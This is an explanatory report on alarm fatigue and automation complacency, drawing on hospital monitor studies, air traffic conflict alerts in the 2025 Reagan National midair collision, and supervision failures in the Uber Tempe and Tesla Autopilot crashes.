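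Alarm-related deaths do not always involve fatigue. Somebody may have switched the alarm off, set the wrong limits or failed to connect a sensor. Philips cites 35 deaths related to monitor alarms in Pennsylvania since 2004, at least nine of them directly attributed to alarm fatigue. Fatigue can be hard to separate from other causes. In one case from the 2025 interviews, a patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped while the nurse had her back turned, and the alarm did not sound because somebody had silenced it. Needless alarms may have led to the silencing, but the nurse did not ignore a sounding alarm.

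It is also hard to know whether a faster response would have saved a patient. In Drew's month of data, six patients had ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, for at least 30 seconds. Three had asked not to be resuscitated, and all three died. Staff tried to resuscitate the other three, and two of them died.

A nurse on the Philadelphia ward could foresee that one of her alarms would eventually be serious, but she had little basis for predicting which. She also could not adjust the limits herself, because the hospital required a doctor's order. Hospitals were better placed to foresee harm because they could count their alarms. The Joint Commission also warned them in April 2013 in *Sentinel Event Alert 50*, which specifically mentions default settings that staff leave unchanged. Manufacturers knew that their settings favoured false alarms over missed emergencies, and could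 test how often their programs failed to detect a heartbeat that was visible in another trace.

### Attempts to reduce the alarms

Many remedies reduce the number of alarms. Far fewer studies have tested whether nurses then respond faster, and fewer still whether patients do better.

*Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) reports a randomised trial in two neuroscience intensive care units in San Francisco. One unit lowered the oxygen level that triggered an alarm and lengthened the delay before it sounded. Drew's paper describes what appears to be the same trial, with a limit of 88% instead of 90% and a delay of 20 seconds. Oxygen alarms became less frequent in the unit with the new settings and more frequent in the other, and the difference was significant. Mammone concluded that the change was safe, but the main outcome was the alarm rate, and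 two units are too few to detect a rare harm.

An earlier analysis by Welch, cited by Drew and colleagues, estimated that extending the alarm delay from 5 to 15 seconds could remove 70% of alarms. Welch used stored data, so no patient experienced the longer delay and the analysis could not measure harm. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) found similar potential to reduce alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, where 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. That figure is also a count of alarms, not a measure of harm, and some brief dips in oxygen may have ended because a nurse intervened.

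Mammone's trial also tested daily skin preparation with new, high-quality electrodes. This did not reduce technical alarms, critical arrhythmia alarms or the share of arrhythmia alarms that were false. The reason may be that better electrodes mainly improve the signal, and only about 9% of false arrhythmia alarms in Drew's data came with a poor signal. Better electrodes do not prevent false alarms caused by patient movement or by software that does not use all the available traces. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which cardiac alarms fell by 9% to 50%, but those studies combined skin preparation with adjusted alarm limits.

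Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse caring for the patient with 211 alarms an hour could have raised the heart-rate limit to 150 and silenced the alarm for a rhythm the staff already knew about. Such adjustments are easy to forget. Staff had switched on the monitor's pacemaker mode for only a third of the patients with pacemakers, and the Swedish staff said they rarely adapted limits to individual patients. Drew and colleagues propose that the monitor prompt the nurse to change a limit after repeated alarms, but they did not test this.

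The researchers persuaded their own hospital to silence alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a disturbance that, according to guidelines, needs no treatment. They expected this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total. Another hospital project had instead given the same rhythm the highest alarm level to make sure that nurses looked at it.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reported that the share of alarms intensive care nurses dealt with effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after they received a manual on handling alarms. An effective response meant checking the cause and either acting on it or telling a doctor. More than half of alarms still got an ineffective response, such as being silenced without investigation. The comparison did not measure harm to patients.

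An AI filter could in principle learn from many past alarms which ones are needless, but somebody first has to label those alarms. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) describes a way to label intensive care alarms by whether they required action. This is groundwork for a filter, and the paper does not measure response times or patient harm.

Alarms can be hard to label correctly for training a filter. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that 67% of lower-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them. The monitor's records did not show whether the baby had recovered without help or a nurse had repositioned the baby or turned up the oxygen. A filter trained on such records could learn to suppress alarms that nurses had been acting on.

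### What a quieter ward might miss

Drew's arrhythmia data allow a rough estimate of how many true alarms a good filter would suppress. Of the alarms the nurse scientists could classify, 1,405 were true and 11,251 were false. A filter that removed 90% of the false alarms and kept 99% of the true ones would leave about 1,125 false and 1,391 true alarms, raising the share of true alarms from 11% to 55%. It would also suppress about 14 true alarms in a month. Nobody would be worse off if all of these signalled accelerated ventricular rhythm, but if one signalled a stopped heart, a patient could die because no alarm sounded.

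A delay postpones the alarm for a lasting emergency rather than suppressing it. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device kept correcting the rhythm. A ten-second delay would have prevented 143 of them. A 30-second delay would have prevented only 13 more, and each of the 12 alarms for life-threatening events would have sounded another 20 seconds later. Drew's group considered 30 seconds too long.

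Trials need to be very large to rule out harm such as missed emergencies. If no patient in a group of *n* suffers a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If a hospital missed no emergencies among 461 patients in a month, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about one in 154 patients. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 patients with no missed emergencies.

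The expected benefit is uncertain too. Quieter nights would help patients sleep, but the safety argument depends on nurses answering the remaining alarms sooner. The 2017 study found no sign that a quieter two hours had that effect. Nurses may need months of mostly true alarms before they trust them, so a trial of a few weeks could miss the improvement.

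## Collision alerts in air traffic control

Hospital researchers struggled to test whether needless alarms slow the response to real ones, partly because real emergencies were rare. Air traffic control offers a better test because researchers can work out afterwards from radar tracks whether two aircraft were really about to come too close, and can tell from voice recordings when a controller spoke to the pilots. Two groups in the US used such records to study conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft may be about to lose their required separation. Both found many unnecessary alerts, but the group that looked for a cry-wolf effect found none. On 29 January 2025, a conflict alert sounded in the tower at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, 26 seconds before an airliner and an army helicopter collided, killing all 67 people aboard.

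### How the software predicts a conflict

The basic method appears in Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai's *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. The software projects each aircraft's path forward from its radar track, then calculates how far apart the two aircraft will be at each moment. In simplified form, an alert starts if

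|r + v × t| ≤ D for some t between 0 and T

where r is the position of one aircraft relative to the other, v is its relative velocity, D is the smallest safe distance and T is how far ahead the software looks.

Suppose a helicopter is 2 miles ahead of an airplane at the same height, 0.3 miles to one side of its path, and the gap is closing at 0.05 miles a second (180 knots). If neither turns, they will be within half a mile of each other in 32 seconds. With illustrative settings of half a mile for D and 40 seconds for T, the alert sounds immediately. If T is 20 seconds instead, the alert sounds 12 seconds later, or never if the helicopter turns away first. A longer T gives the controller more time but produces more alerts for conflicts that would have resolved themselves.

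When a collision alert sounds, the helicopter's pilot may already have seen the airplane and agreed to pass behind it. The FAA sets no minimum distance for this practice, called pilot-applied visual separation. Without it, controllers at Reagan National would have to keep an airliner and a helicopter 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. The agreement exists only in a radio conversation, and Allendoerfer's group noted that the software could not detect it. The alert therefore sounds the same as it would if neither pilot had seen the other aircraft. If the helicopter's pilot does have the right airplane in sight, the alert is a nuisance alarm.

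### Which alerts were unnecessary

The FAA commissioned the 2007 study after a midair collision and a near miss with an antenna, in which controllers seemed to have missed an alert or not responded to it properly. The researchers gathered data from five en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. They matched 607 conflict alerts with voice recordings and listened to the five minutes before and after each alert for any message that addressed the conflict.

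They found no such message for 62% of the en route alerts and 44% of the terminal ones. None of these alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft properly separated. The researchers inferred that the situations had resolved themselves. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated that the same percentages of conflict alerts were unnecessary.

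The 2007 report also gives a higher estimate, that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances. This estimate appears to include alerts that were redundant because the controller had already acted, which was the case for 67% of the aircraft that received a response. Adding 67% of the answered alerts to the unanswered ones gives about 81% for terminal facilities and 87% for en route centres.

A controller's silence on the radio after an alert is imperfect evidence that the alert was useless. The controller may have checked the two aircraft because of the alert and sensibly decided to wait, or may have missed the alert and been lucky. Both cases would count as "no response". Many of the aircraft were also in a special category, such as military flights in reserved airspace, whose movements controllers had often arranged in advance.

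The length of the alerts is separate evidence that nuisance alerts are common, though it does not support a figure as high as 87%. Allendoerfer and colleagues calculated that a controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to recognise a problem, discuss it and change the aircraft's path. In the facilities where they could measure duration, 31% of en route alerts ended within 12 seconds and 36% of terminal alerts within 15 seconds, too soon for a response to the alert to have ended them.

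Some staff had muffled another kind of alert, which warns that an aircraft is too low. Allendoerfer's group recounts that accident investigators found its loudspeaker at one facility covered with paper and masking tape.

### A field test of the cry-wolf effect

No alert in the FAA's sample led to an operational error, so the study could not show whether nuisance alerts made controllers worse at handling alerts about real danger. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) noted in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that people had partly blamed some aircraft collisions on this effect.

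*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the conference version of the study by Wickens and colleagues, covers 497 alerts at five facilities. The researchers used radar tracks to judge whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or height, and how long this took. They judged 47% of the alerts false. The facilities with the most false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts or slower responses to them. Either would be expected if false alerts taught controllers to ignore the system. Those facilities also did not have more losses of separation. The researchers concluded that "cry-wolf appeared to be absent".

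They attributed this to controllers often acting before the alert. A controller who watches the traffic and separates aircraft early does not depend on the alert, so false alerts are unlikely to delay her. The FAA's finding that two-thirds of responses came before the alert is consistent with this explanation.

This study is the strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect, because it observed controllers at work. But an alert matters most when the controller has not noticed the conflict, and the study probably contained few such cases. About 263 of its alerts were true. If controllers had already acted on two-thirds of them, as in the FAA's data, about 88 would remain, or roughly 18 per facility. A modest delay in responding would be hard to detect with so few alerts. The study also compared only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic, staffing and training as well as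 in false alerts.

Also, more than half of the alerts were true, as in the laboratory experiment that found only a small cry-wolf effect. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes a much worse system in West African upper airspace, where experts judged 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months to be false. The researchers surveyed 26 controllers about the effects, but the two alerts that might have been true were too few to measure whether responses to true alerts had slowed.

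### From en route centres to a busy tower

Wickens's result may not carry over to a tower like Reagan National's, because en route controllers often have time to let a situation develop. In the FAA study, which covered both kinds of facility, controllers who first responded after the alert typically took 78 seconds to warn a pilot about other traffic. At Reagan National, a warning 78 seconds after the alert would have come 52 seconds after the collision.

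Controllers also need spare attention to act early. Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by the NTSB's chairwoman that includes the accident report's full analysis, cites a study of how quickly expert tower controllers noticed abnormal events. Their average time ranged from 14 to 204 seconds, depending on the event. A tower controller handling a dozen aircraft may not notice a conflict before an alert signals it.

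The most important difference between en route and tower control is what counts as acting early. An en route controller who turns an aircraft can watch the turn on radar, but a tower controller who approves visual separation relies on a pilot to keep the aircraft apart and cannot see whether that pilot is looking at the right airplane. Visual separation accounted for only 4% of responses in the FAA study, but it was the main way of separating helicopters from airliners at Reagan National in good weather.

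The controller in that collision had acted about a minute and a half before the alert, telling the helicopter crew about the jet and approving visual separation. If the aircraft had missed each other, the FAA researchers' method would have counted the alert as redundant because he had already acted. Early action protects against a cry-wolf effect only if the action works, or if the controller can tell when it has not.

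### The alert near Reagan National

The airliner, a regional jet arriving from Wichita, was lining up to land on runway 33. The army helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on Helicopter Route 4, which passed beneath the approach to that runway. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's analysis and full report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| Seconds before the collision | In the tower | In the aircraft |
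|---|---|---|
| About 120 | Controller points out the jet and approves visual separation | Helicopter's instructor pilot reports it in sight, probably looking at another airplane |
| 26 | Conflict alert starts | |
| 20 | Controller asks if the helicopter crew has the jet in sight | |
| 19 | | Jet's own warning system announces "Traffic, traffic" |
| 17 | Controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet | A microphone key pressed in the helicopter blocks the words "pass behind" |
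| Soon after | Controller approves visual separation again | Instructor pilot again reports an aircraft in sight |
| 6 | | Instructor pilot tells the pilot to move left |

The aircraft were 1.6 miles apart when the alert started, according to Soper's presentation to the NTSB, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). The controller responded in about six seconds, part of which he spent finishing an exchange with another helicopter. So quick a response is hard to reconcile with a strong cry-wolf effect. However, the alert may not have prompted him, since he recalled noticing the conflict during his visual scan.

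His two colleagues responded less. The assistant controller, whose main duties included watching for conflicts, heard the alert while writing down what the helicopters were doing. The supervisor saw the collision but did not remember the alert. The NTSB attributed his reduced alertness to complacency and to more than four hours of work in the tower, including over two as supervisor. It is not clear from his lack of memory whether he heard the alert and dismissed it. The same is true of the hospital staff who could not recall a dying patient's alarms.

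The controller's choice of words mattered more than those six seconds. FAA rules required a safety alert, which gives the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an instruction such as a turn or climb, ending with "immediately". He instead asked a question, which the NTSB thought took less mental effort under pressure. It concluded that a proper safety alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision.

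The question was also a poor check, because a pilot watching the wrong airplane would answer "yes" as readily as one watching the right airplane. The Royal Majesty's officers had the same problem when they checked their GPS by plotting positions from it. If the controller had given a direction, such as "ten o'clock", the instructor pilot would have known where to look, and this might have revealed his mistake.

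### What the NTSB found about the alert

Reagan National's software used three methods to detect conflicts, each based on either where aircraft were heading or where they already were. Whichever method detected a conflict, the controller heard the same sound and saw the same flashing "CA" beside each aircraft and the same entry in a list, so he had to work out how serious the conflict was.

Controllers said they often heard these alerts, including for aircraft on diverging paths. In the 30 minutes before the accident, the alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions, though a single alert could last through several of them. Investigators reviewed radar recordings of the final 18 minutes and found five separate alerts.

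The NTSB concluded that indicating severity would reduce controllers' mental workload and probably speed their reactions to the most critical alerts. In a presentation on human performance, also titled *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), Wilson called desensitisation "a concern", but the NTSB did not find that it had slowed this controller. The NTSB's analysis cites the FAA's 2007 study on nuisance alerts but not Wickens's result, which is a reason to treat desensitisation at the tower as a plausible risk rather than an established cause.

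### Workload and expectation

The controller was doing two jobs, directing airplanes and helicopters. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he was handling about ten aircraft, but did not ask for help because a helicopter then left. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was handling 12. In the last two minutes there were 29 transmissions between him and the aircraft, about one every four seconds.

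Enough staff were on duty to separate the two jobs. The supervisor saw no need to, and later said there had been only one helicopter at a time, though there had been five at the earlier peak. According to Soper, the wording of the tower's rules on the helicopter position had softened from "must be open" in 2016 to "should normally be decombined" in 2024. Managers had also stopped requiring supervisors to record why they combined the positions. Together, these decisions made it easier for an exception to become routine.

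The controller also expected the helicopter to stay clear, because its instructor pilot had said that he could see the jet. The NTSB reasoned that visual separation had worked so often that controllers would find it harder to notice when it was failing. This resembles automation complacency, but the controller trusted a procedure that depended on another person, and no automated system had indicated that all was well. The tower's alert system correctly warned of danger, and he acted within seconds, so automation bias poorly describes his error.

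Helicopter crews had also drifted from procedure. Controllers wanted them to accept visual separation early to keep traffic moving, and one army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had found it. The accident crew's instructor pilot answered the controller almost immediately, although several airplanes would have looked like a cluster of lights near the horizon. Poor radio reception had also cut the word "circling" from the controller's description of the jet's approach. Only 5% to 7% of northbound arrivals used runway 33, so the instructor probably expected the jet to be among the airplanes approaching the main runway, to his right. His instruction to move left makes sense if he was trying to avoid one of those airplanes.

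The NTSB's investigation summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the FAA's placement of the helicopter route first among the probable causes. It also lists the FAA's failure to review the routes or act on recommendations, the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation, and the tower team's overload. It does not list the tower's conflict alert as a cause.

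### What the FAA could foresee

Someone with the route chart, the approach path and the altimeter tolerances could have identified the route's danger without any accident data. A helicopter at the maximum height of 200 feet over the river's eastern bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33, and the gap would be smaller if the helicopter flew further west. Permitted errors in a helicopter's altimeter system could total more than 100 feet. The accident crew's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew would have believed they were below the limit when they collided with the jet at about 278 feet.

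The FAA also had full or limited access to several records of close approaches:

| Record | Period | Close approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks of airplanes and helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet |
| Automated risk-detection system | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 a month within 1 mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically |
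| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports describing close calls with helicopters |

These counts overlap, and visual separation may have been working as intended in many of the encounters. That ambiguity could have reassured managers. The FAA had not used the radar data to track close encounters before the accident. Its automated system generated 874 reports of potentially risky operations around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the reports as a near midair collision.

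Controllers had given a much more specific warning. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area as the 2025 accident. Tower staff formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 in that area. The FAA did neither, and members recalled getting little explanation. The group also proposed marking collision "hot spots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hot spots were for hazards on the ground.

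The army knew less because it had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data and its pilots had filed no reports of near midair collisions in the area. In the radar data, 260 of 523 helicopter flights exceeded the maximum height at some point on the section of Route 4 that included the accident site. The data did not show how many were army flights, but military users made up about 79% of the helicopter tracks.

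The controller could foresee that visual separation might fail, which is why he asked again, but he could not easily know that it had failed this time. The FAA needed only to recognise that some pilot would eventually look at the wrong airplane, on a route where a mistake left almost no room.

In March 2025, after the NTSB called the risk intolerable, the FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts.

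### Changing the alerts

The NTSB recommended that the FAA make conflict alerts more noticeable and informative according to the conflict's severity, then train controllers to use them. An FAA manager testified that already available software improvements could give each of the three detection methods its own colour or sound.

FAA researchers had already recommended graded alerts in 2007, along with a "snooze" function that would let a controller silence an alert until the situation worsened. They also wanted the FAA to base the look-ahead time on how long controllers take to identify and resolve a conflict. More recently, the FAA funded *A Handbook for Signal Design* (2025), a book on alarms in air traffic control by Ruskin and Ruskin, two professors of anaesthesia.

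A graded alert would help only if its highest grade stayed rare. At an airport where helicopters routinely passed within a few hundred feet of jets, software that measured severity by distance alone could soon have given controllers frequent urgent alerts. Moving the helicopter route removes many of those alerts and the danger that causes them.

Cockpit alerts involve the same trade-off. The jet's collision-avoidance system warned its pilots of traffic but did not instruct them to climb, because it suppresses such instructions below 900 feet during descent, partly to avoid nuisance alerts near airports. Under airline rules, the pilots were not to manoeuvre on a traffic warning alone. In simulations of the accident, a newer system that could give instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90%. The NTSB asked the FAA to require the newer system and to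 study whether it could safely give instructions at lower heights. It also recommended that traffic warnings announce the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height, so that busy pilots would know where to look.

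## Supervising automated driving: the Uber test car and Tesla Autopilot

Air traffic controllers train for years before they supervise traffic alone, but a driver can start supervising an automated system just by buying a car. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches, according to Automotive Fleet's *Recent Study Questions Safety of Partial Automation in Vehicles* (2024). As Kahn and colleagues point out, drivers often learn what such a system can do while using it, sometimes from the notes that come with a software update, and nobody tests them on it.

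An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a Tesla on Autopilot killed another in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. Neither driver was watching the road. Investigators in the Uber case and a jury in the Tesla case had to decide how much of that inattention each company should have expected.

### What the driver has to do

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Volvo's Pilot Assist, Tesla's Autopilot and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are all Level 2, so the driver remains responsible for safety throughout. The driver has to watch the traffic, know whether the system is on, and step in when it makes a mistake, often without any alert.

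A driver supervising an automated car may struggle to know when to step in. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) towards a stationary queue. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If the system usually starts braking 120 metres from a queue, the driver has 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to notice that it hasn't braked and press the pedal herself. She could brake earlier, but she would be overriding a system that almost always stops in time, without finding out whether it would have stopped this time. Each time she waits and the car brakes, she has more reason to wait the next time.

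Drivers can need far longer than 1.5 seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites research in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when the situation was not critical. At 67 mph, a car travels about 57 to 770 metres in that time.

### A month with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars for four weeks and filmed them to see how habits develop over a longer period than a laboratory session. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covers ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. The longer the volunteers used the system, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off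 the wheel.

The study's best-known figure, a 17-fold difference in how likely drivers were to take both hands off the wheel, has been reported against two different baselines. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), in a correction added after publication, says drivers were 17 times as likely to do so after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed the same ten drivers alongside 19 others, gives the 17-fold difference as that between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the second fortnight. In that analysis, the odds with Pilot Assist rose about tenfold from the first fortnight to the second.

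Hands-off time with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. But the researchers had data on only about one hour of highway driving with the system on in the second fortnight, so 6.2% is less than four minutes in total across ten people.

The 2024 paper also measured how much of their highway driving time people spent on distractions that used both eyes and hands, such as phones, food and the car's own screen:

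| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B. This looks like growing complacency, although group B's increase came from eating, grooming and similar activities, and a few long episodes could account for much of it in only 0.6 hours of driving. Distraction hardly changed in group C, which provided most of the data, because its drivers were already distracted about a third of the time in the first two weeks.

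Group C may have become complacent within days, too quickly to show up in a comparison of fortnights. Its drivers also did more highway driving, and their training emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Volvo had also updated the software between groups. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people do more non-driving tasks while a car steers itself than it is for any particular account of how the habit develops.

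A study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, found that drivers at first paid more attention to their surroundings with automation than without it. After six to eight weeks, their attention when using automation on simple highways had fallen. Recordings of brain activity showed no matching loss of engagement, so drivers who look around less may still be mentally engaged, although they are less likely to see a hazard.

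These studies are small or short. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) sets out a plan to compare how more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months, behave when the system is on and when it is available but off.

Wang and Zhou's 2026 data on 364 drivers provide some evidence that people do keep watch. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the researchers' model of human driving predicted. The researchers found this by comparing approaches that ended in a takeover with approaches on the same drives that did not, where the system stayed on. The comparison shows what tends to precede a takeover, but not how often drivers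 missed a problem that called for one.

Taking over did not end the danger immediately. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the gap was still closing when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision came in the five seconds after the system switched off rather than the five seconds before. Some of this is unavoidable because a gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect, whoever is driving.

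### What attention reminders teach

Most partly automated cars remind drivers to pay attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, the screen showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, the car beeped, then sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

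Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated reminders fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers also ended the first reminders about half a second sooner. This is the opposite of alarm habituation, probably because a driver who ignores the reminders loses the use of Autopilot, whereas a nurse can leave an alarm for ten minutes and usually find the patient well.

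Drivers did not become more attentive, though. In the periods around first reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. Drivers also looked away and did other things more. They seem to have learned how long they could look away before they had to nudge the wheel. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, blamed the training, saying that if drivers learn that attention means nudging the wheel, "that's exactly what they'll do".

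The sensor was also poor at detecting whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. In about half of the first reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so the reminder was a false alarm if it was meant to detect hands off the wheel. The driver also had a hand on the wheel in eight of the nine lockouts that the researchers could check. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts in the study, so the lockouts are weak evidence about drivers in general.

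### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's prototype driving system, which was supposed to drive by itself while an operator in the driver's seat stood by to take over. This account of the crash comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), except where another source is cited.

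| Seconds before impact | How the software classed Herzberg | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Began tracking her |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | "Other" and vehicle, alternately | Predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted the same |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around a stationary object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
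| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert |

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its class. Each time the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it never built up a record of Herzberg walking steadily across the road. Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber had also not programmed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

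Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because the system gave false alarms, and they did not want the car to brake or swerve violently for hazards that did not exist. During that second, the software was to check the hazard or the operator was to take over, but the system did not alert her. When the second ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow the car gently and sound the alert.

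By a rough calculation, hard braking starting 1.2 seconds before impact could not have stopped the car in time, but it could have cut the impact speed from about 40 mph to about 25 mph. When the software first detected Herzberg, the car was about 110 metres away and needed about 30 metres to stop.

Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Uber said the two were incompatible, according to Streetsblog USA. These decisions left the operator as the only safeguard against a mistake by the prototype.

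### The operator and the second seat

A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down towards her phone at the bottom of the centre console. She looked up about a second before the impact, took hold of the wheel just before it and braked just after. She had been looking down for about a third of the trip. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the programme and was checking work messages on another phone.

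The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which it inferred from her behaviour. People also look at phones in ordinary cars, but a driver who is steering soon has to look up to stay in her lane, and automation removes that need. The operator also knew that she was testing an unfinished system on a public road at night, which called for frequent checking. Moray and Inagaki's objection that missed failures do not prove someone checked too little is weak here because the camera recorded where she looked.

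The NTSB also concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or taken effective steps against it. The company forbade operators to use phones but rarely reviewed the camera footage that could show whether they obeyed. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, while General Motors' Cruise still used two, according to Fortune. The second person had mainly recorded events on a computer, but would probably have noticed an operator looking down so often. Uber's self-driving unit also had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

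The operator could easily foresee that looking away might lead to a collision, even if she could not foresee how the software would fail. Uber could foresee that operators would look away. It could also foresee that its software would depend on them, since it had designed the braking delay on the assumption that somebody was watching.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also included Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's impairment and her crossing outside a crosswalk.

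In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Critics cite the case as an example of blaming the person nearest the machine for a wider failure.

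Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. It closed its Arizona test programme in 2018 and resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December with two people in each car. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora.

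### What Tesla knew about inattentive drivers

Tesla had early evidence from inside the company. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 email by Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, written after he tested Autopilot: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". He had been absorbed in emails and calls, which he acknowledged was not a recommended use.

Weeks later, in Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the truck driver's failure to give way, the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation, and a design that let him disengage for so long. In 2017 it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find better ways of sensing whether a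 driver was engaged. All of them replied except Tesla.

In March 2018 an Apple engineer, Walter Huang, died in Mountain View, California, when Autopilot steered his Tesla into a damaged highway barrier. The NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone, and that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed to his complacency. A year later, in Delray Beach, Florida, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck, much as in Williston.

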